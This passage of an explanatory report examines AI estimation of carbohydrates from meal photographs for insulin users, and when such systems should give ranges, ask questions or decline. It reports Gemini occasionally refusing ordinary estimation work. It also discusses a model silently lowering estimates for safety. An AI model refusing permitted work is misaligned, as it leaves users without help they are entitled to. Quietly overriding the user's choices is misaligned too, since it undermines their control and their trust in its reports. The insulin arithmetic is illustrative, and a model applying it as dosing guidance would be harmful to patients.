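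Someone who stopped entering meals would probably have higher glucose after eating, because injected insulin acts slowly and a system without a meal entry can respond only once glucose starts to change. When Buckingham and colleagues had people skip the dose before a lunch containing about 48 g of carbohydrate, glucose peaked at an average of 243 mg/dl, compared with 180 mg/dl when they took it. The pump delivered 2.9 more units after lunch than it otherwise would have, but too late to prevent the peak.

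Small meals are easier to manage without a meal entry. In *The CRUMB study*, a 2026 pilot with 20 young people, two commercial systems brought glucose back to its starting level after breakfasts of 30 g that nobody had entered.

### Injections, large errors and rare harm

The trials with automated pumps support a moderate version of the argument that exact carbohydrate counts are unnecessary. A pump that adjusts insulin every few minutes can compensate for many errors of 10 or 15 g, and for people who count badly or forget to dose, a simple entry may work as well or better. This doesn't apply to people who inject insulin, because no device withholds insulin if their glucose falls after an injection. For them, the older limits of 10 and 20 g are the better guide.

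Automated systems sometimes lose this protection as well. Control-IQ, for example, returns to fixed background delivery after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to the ADCES comparison. A user who relied on rough entries would then need a better estimate at short notice.

A pump also can't correct a very large overdose. In the experiment with the enlarged breakfast dose, the pump normally delivered about 4 units in the four hours after the meal, so stopping completely could have withheld only those 4 units. Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst answer in Street's tests would have led to an overdose of 11.3 units. Meal-size classes protect against such answers, because nobody can enter more than the largest class, but they can make smaller mistakes worse. If an estimate of 76 g for a 60 g meal pushes the entry from "medium" to "large", an error of 16 g becomes one of 30 g.

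Rare harms are the hardest to rule out with trials of this size. In the SNAQ group, 22 people used the app for three weeks, a total of about 1.3 years of use. At the rate of severe lows that McGill and colleagues cite for type 1 diabetes, the group would have about half an event on average in that time, and a 61% chance of having none. If the app doubled the risk, the chance of having none would still be 38%, so the absence of severe lows is very weak evidence that the app is safe.

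A trial would need about 60 patient-years in each group, or roughly 250 people per group for three months, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would need more if severe lows are less common with automated pumps.

Such a trial should also record what people do to avoid low glucose. Rayhan Lal, an endocrinologist at Stanford who uses an automated system without meal entries, told MedTech Dive that he wants this information from the new trials. Time in range can look excellent because someone ate to stop a fall in glucose. In Buckingham and colleagues' test of the enlarged dose, the median time in low glucose was zero, although a quarter of the participants had eaten extra carbohydrate.

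## When to give a range, ask a question or decline

Someone who has a range instead of a single estimate still has to choose one dose, one meal-size class or one gripper width. The best choice depends on how wide the range is and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If no choice is good enough, the system can ask for more information or leave the estimate to someone else.

### Which number to act on

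Suppose each gram by which the chosen number is too high costs c_over, and each gram by which it is too low costs c_under. Let p be the probability that the true value lies below the chosen number. Raising the number by a gram then costs c_over with probability p and saves c_under with probability 1 − p. Raising it pays until the two balance:

p × c_over = (1 − p) × c_under, so p = c_under ÷ (c_under + c_over).

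The p quantile is the number that the true value has probability p of falling below. If overestimating and underestimating by the same amount are equally bad, the best estimate is the median, which is the 50% quantile. A robot gripper that opens too wide wastes a little time, but one that opens too narrow hits the object. If underestimating the object's width is nine times as bad per millimetre as overestimating it, the gripper should open to the 90% quantile.

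This example uses insulin to illustrate the arithmetic and is not dosing advice. Suppose the median estimate for a meal is 50 g of carbohydrate, and overestimating by a gram does four times as much harm as underestimating by a gram. Then p is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve. If the 90% interval runs from 50 ÷ k to 50 × k, the 20% quantile is 50 ÷ k^0.51.

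The number to act on is about 43 g with k = 1.35, the factor that worked for Lian's network on cafeteria dishes, and about 34 g with k = 2.07, the factor Lian got from a wider mix of photographs. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the dose is 4.3 or 3.4 units instead of 5.

If a model reports a factor of 1.35 when the true factor is 2.07, the user acts on 43 g, and the meal has about a 36% chance of containing less than that, instead of the intended 20%. The table compares four choices at that true factor, with a penalty of one point for each gram too few and four points for each gram too many.

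| Number acted on | Chance that it is too high | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g, the median | 50% | 39 points |
| 43 g, from the overconfident interval | 36% | 31 points |
| 34 g, the true 20% quantile | 20% | 28 points |
| 24 g, the bottom of the 90% interval | 5% | 32 points |

Even the overconfident interval gives most of the possible benefit here, because it moves the choice in the right direction. Always taking the bottom of the interval leaves the dose about 3 units short on average, although it sounds safest.

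These results depend on harm growing in proportion to the error. A surplus of five units is probably more than five times as dangerous as a surplus of one. If so, large overdoses would count for more, the best number would be below 34 g, and overconfidence would do more harm than the table shows.

A safety margin also has to vary from meal to meal. If an app lowered every estimate by the same 14%, users would cancel the margin by adjusting their insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. That adjustment would only partly cancel a margin that is larger for a stew than for an apple.

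### When no number is good enough

In the example, the best choice has an average penalty of 12 points when the factor is 1.35 and 28 points when it is 2.07. If weighing the food is as bad for the user as a 15-point penalty, it makes sense to accept the estimate with the narrower range and weigh the meal when the range is wider. This is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the expected penalty of its best answer is below a limit.

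For quantities, the limit should apply to the expected loss, not to a confidence percentage. A snack with a median of 10 g and a factor of 2.07 has an expected loss of about 6 points, because even a large percentage error is only a few grams. A pasta dish with a median of 120 g and a factor of 1.35 has an expected loss of about 29. Under a rule that declined whenever the percentage range was wide, the user would have to weigh the snack but not the pasta.

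Declining more often lowers the error on the remaining answers, but someone still has to estimate the meals the system declines. Suppose a model's errors average 6 g on 60 plates, 15 g on 30 plates and 40 g on 10 plates, and the system can tell these groups apart. The table shows what happens if it declines the hardest plates and users then either guess, with an average error of 18 g, or weigh the food, with an average error of 3 g.

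| Plates answered | Average error on those | All 100 plates, if users guess the rest | All 100 plates, if users weigh the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 g | 12.1 g | 12.1 g |
| 90 | 9.0 g | 9.9 g | 8.4 g |
| 60 | 6.0 g | 10.8 g | 4.8 g |

A developer who looked only at the second column would decline 40 plates. That is right if users will weigh the food on kitchen scales. If they guess instead, declining the 30 medium plates replaces errors of 15 g with errors of 18 g.

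The gains also depend on how well the system's confidence signal predicts which estimates will have larger errors. If the signal is unrelated to error size, the plates the system estimates are no easier than the ones it declines, and their average error stays at 12.1 g however many it declines.

### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have worked out a rule for asking questions in more detail than food researchers have. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask a person. One of their examples is the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

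1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option.
3. It keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from 400 scenarios in which people had marked the right action. If the right action had a probability of at least 0.2 in about 90% of these scenarios, a threshold of 0.2 keeps the right action about 90% of the time. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both meet the threshold, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.08, only the plastic bowl meets it, so the robot acts.

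The guarantee covers success at the task, because a person who answers correctly will pick the right action whenever it is among the options. Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% in a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food. With KnowNo, the plans were right in 76% of the trials, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. A simpler rule that added up the model's own probabilities also reached 76%, but the robot asked at 72% of the steps, compared with 58% under KnowNo. The robot still asked at least one question in 92% of the trials with KnowNo.

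A weaker model makes this system slower but not less reliable. In a kitchen task, the robot needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of content. It reached the target reliability with both, though newer models have long since replaced them. In a simulated test, telling the model to list the plausible options itself gave the worst results of any method. Similarly, asking a model for an interval tends to produce one that is too narrow.

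KnowNo's rule doesn't carry over directly to grams, because an interval always contains many numbers and the system would always ask. It could instead count the different actions those numbers lead to. If an insulin pen delivers whole units and the dose is one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate, every value from 46 to 54 g rounds to 5 units, so the system doesn't need to ask. It would ask if the range were 38 to 62 g, because the dose could then be 4, 5 or 6 units.

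The question would have to change too. A robot can ask "Which bowl?", but the app shouldn't ask whether the plate holds 45 or 150 g, because people use it to find that out. Users can say whether it is a side plate or a dinner plate, and in the earlier example with the two plates of rice, that answer is enough to choose between the two weights.

### Wrong answers, risk and unfamiliar pictures

Ren and colleagues name two main limits of the guarantee. It assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. The first assumption means that it doesn't cover vision errors. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses the second by aiming for questions that are both informative and easy to answer. Wrong answers could lower success to 84% if, for example, the options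 include the right one 90% of the time, the robot asks in 60% of cases, and people answer 10% of its questions wrongly.

Other successors change what the system does with its uncertainty. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen instructions for testing such methods, mentions a 2024 version of KnowNo that also takes into account how risky each uncertain action is. This applies the same idea as weighting overestimates more heavily.

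*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a third response for cases in which a question can't help. The system predicts the outcomes of several robot movements, describes them in words and has a VLM choose among them or pick "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one movement, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several, the robot asks what the user meant. If it leaves only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and show it how. The system did 30% better in ambiguous situations than earlier methods that didn't calibrate the VLM. A similar case for meals would be a restaurant curry whose ingredients the diner doesn't know either.

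*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in which a vision-language model (VLM) misidentifies an object. For example, a robot is told to "pass me the hairspray" and the VLM points to the disinfectant. Zhang and colleagues argue that any confidence signal taken from the VLM inherits its biases, so their program looks up similar past requests with known answers and checks how often the VLM was right. A request is hard if the VLM was often wrong on similar ones, and unfamiliar if there are few similar ones.

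In a test with the open model Molmo, this raised accuracy only from 78.3% to 79.6%, but a score for separating right objects from wrong ones rose from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100. When the past requests came from a different kind of scene, the method helped little but didn't make the results worse. The robot could also get a better view, for instance by moving an object that blocked the target. A diner can likewise lift the top slice of bread before taking the photograph.

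### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the trouble of answering. In the insulin example, suppose an answer narrows the factor from 2.07 to 1.35. The median may move up or down, but the average loss falls from 28 to about 13 points. The question is therefore worth asking if answering it causes the user less than about 15 points of trouble.

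The gain depends heavily on what the question is about. In *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-5 (since replaced by newer models) on 195 dishes, giving it increasing amounts of information. Of these dishes, 96 came from a recipe website and 74 from the SNAPMe collection of people's own meal photographs. Nutritionists cooked and weighed the other 25. The "hidden details" in the table are the type and amount of fat and sweetener, the fat content of dairy products and the type of meat.

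| Information given | Energy error | Fat error | Carbohydrate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 123 kcal | 8.7 g | 11.7 g |
| Photograph and hidden details | 92 kcal | 5.9 g | 10.8 g |
| Photograph and all ingredients with amounts | 53 kcal | 4.3 g | 6.2 g |
| All ingredients with amounts, no photograph | 67 kcal | 5.3 g | 6.3 g |

The hidden details cut the energy error by a quarter, mostly because the fat estimates improved. But they barely changed the carbohydrate error, which rose slightly on the 25 weighed dishes, from 8.9 to 9.5 g. Supplying the amount of every ingredient cut the carbohydrate error on those dishes to 5.6 g. A calorie app should therefore ask about the cooking oil, and an app for insulin users should ask how much rice there is. Sugar is worth asking about when the dish has a glaze, like the sweet and sour pork in *OmniFood-Bench*.

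Once the model had the amounts, the photograph made no difference to the average carbohydrate error. It did improve the energy estimates, partly because it showed whether ingredients were raw or cooked. That distinction also matters for carbohydrate in some dishes, since 100 g of dry rice contains far more carbohydrate than 100 g of cooked rice.

Ingredient lists may help less in a kitchen than these results suggest. The recipe website's nutrition values presumably come from the same lists, so a model given the list will come closer to the reference value even if the photograph shows a different portion. The researchers found that such mismatches were frequent. This is less of a concern for the weighed dishes, where the energy error still fell from 75 to 29 kcal.

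It is easier to include an object of known size in a photograph than to supply a list of weights. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs* (Xu, 2026) compared 30 photographs that included such an object with 30 that did not. GPT-4o's average error in food weight was 17.4% with the object and 26.7% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 16.7% and 24.1%. Newer models have replaced both, and the two sets of photographs may have differed in difficulty, but a gain of this kind is expected because scale is ambiguous in a photograph without a reference object.

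Sometimes the best information takes only seconds to get, like the label on the bread packet for Street's cheese sandwich. A photograph of the leftovers improves a food diary but comes too late to inform the insulin dose. A system could try the quickest useful source first, such as a barcode if there is a packet. It could then ask about the plate or request a bank card beside it to show size, and suggest a kitchen scale only if the remaining range still covers several doses.

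### How people respond to ranges and warnings

Nobody seems to have published a trial of how people with diabetes choose a dose when an app shows a range instead of a single number. In the SNAQ trial, which comes closest, users often entered a lower figure than the app's, so many may already apply their own margin. A range could help them choose that margin, or it could lead them to subtract twice, by starting from the lower end and then applying their usual margin.

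A range also has no effect on the dose if everyone picks the middle. The software could avoid this by showing doses instead of grams, such as "3 to 6 units", with a note on which end is riskier.

Warnings work only if they are selective. ChatGPT-5 missed by more than 10 g of carbohydrate on 31% of the Singapore foods. If an app flagged 80% of these foods at random, 31% of both the flagged and unflagged estimates would be that far off, and users would be right to ignore the flag. If it flagged 20% of the foods and caught half of the large errors, 78% of the flagged estimates would be off by more than 10 g, compared with 19% of the others. Nobody has shown that a VLM's confidence score can flag carbohydrate errors this selectively.

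Even correct warnings may add to the worry about low glucose that some SNAQ users reported. A warning that suggests an action, such as "put a bank card beside the plate and try again", is probably less worrying than one that only tells the user the estimate is uncertain.

### A model that sometimes refused

Developers have a practical reason to avoid models that decline. Xu's nutrition assistant uses a VLM to estimate what is in a meal, then updates the user's remaining allowance for the day and recommends the next meal. Gemini 2.5 Flash had slightly smaller average errors in weight and energy than GPT-4o, and recognised more foods (92% against 88%). Xu chose GPT-4o anyway, because Gemini "occasionally refused" to estimate volume and mass, and the rest of the software can't run without a number.

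Gemini's averages presumably leave out the photographs it refused. If those were the hard ones, part of its small lead came from not answering them. A fair comparison would give both models the same photographs and account for the consequences of each refusal.

GPT-4o didn't always give a number either. When Xu tested the finished system on 40 meals, it supplied 96% of the values for energy, carbohydrate and other core nutrients but only 61% of those for vitamins and minerals. The error figures cover only the values it supplied. The software can handle an empty field better than a refusal to do the task. A model that declined in a fixed format, with one field for the missing quantity and another for the information needed to estimate it, might not have been dropped.

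When confidence is low, the assistant in Xu's design works from the user's text alone or asks for clarification. The paper doesn't test how often this happens or whether this step catches bad estimates. Some benchmarks, such as Q-Spatial Bench and UNICBench, directly discourage declining.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

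*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the spec's guidance on ambiguity. The model should ask for clarification when it needs to or offer a safer alternative. It may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

For a carbohydrate estimate, this seems to rule out lowering 50 g to 34 g for safety without telling the user. Doing so would also be dangerous, because the user or the dose calculator might apply the same margin again and end up with 24 g. The model should report the median and the range, and leave the safety margin to whoever knows how harmful an overestimate or underestimate would be.

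These principles don't bind every app built on the model. An earlier post on the same blog, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, the weakest kind of default, which context can override. FoodFinder's prompt, which bans disclaimers and requires one decimal place, could override them. A user would then see "47.5 g" without a disclaimer, even though the model's developer wants it to be open about uncertainty.

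Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company also uses to train its Claude models. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's honesty standard, which includes trying to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". A third-party summary, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, adds that Anthropic considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty, so a flat refusal isn't automatically the safe answer under this document either.

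A developer can test a model's calibration on weighed meals by counting how often its 90% ranges contain the true value. The earlier tests with text questions suggest that many models' ranges would contain it less than 90% of the time.

### When declining leads to a worse guess

The main objection to declining is that people still have to eat, so they will guess, and their guesses may be worse than the app's, as patients' guesses were in the GoCARB study. People also guess least accurately for large meals, and an app that declines when the expected harm from an error is high will decline those meals most often.

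This objection is right about systems that decline without considering what happens next. In the example with 100 plates, leaving the ten hardest to users lowered the overall error because users' guesses for them were off by 18 g and the model's by 40 g. If users' guesses for those ten plates were off by 45 g, leaving the plates to them would raise the overall error from 12.1 to 12.6 g. A developer can't choose the limit without measuring how far off people's guesses are on the plates that are hard for the model, and the studies of VLMs on food don't include that measurement.

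Frequent refusals can also lead users to switch to a model that always answers, as they led Xu to switch to GPT-4o. That model's estimate may be no better and may come without a range.

But the argument doesn't justify answering every time. Some errors are far larger than a person would make, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of 484 g for a plate of paella, and a person's own guess would almost always be closer. A wrong estimate can also make a person's good guess worse. Someone who would have guessed 60 g may move to 85 g after seeing 110 g on the screen, and that 25 g difference changes the dose by 2.5 units of insulin at 1 unit per 10 g.

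A system can usually decline to give a single number and still be useful. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT-5 that asks for ingredients, portions and preparation but will estimate from the photograph alone if the user has nothing to add. For the plate of rice whose size the photograph doesn't show, an app could answer "about 45 g on a side plate or 150 g on a dinner plate" and ask which it is. If the user doesn't know, the difference between the two figures is a reason to measure the plate before anyone injects insulin.
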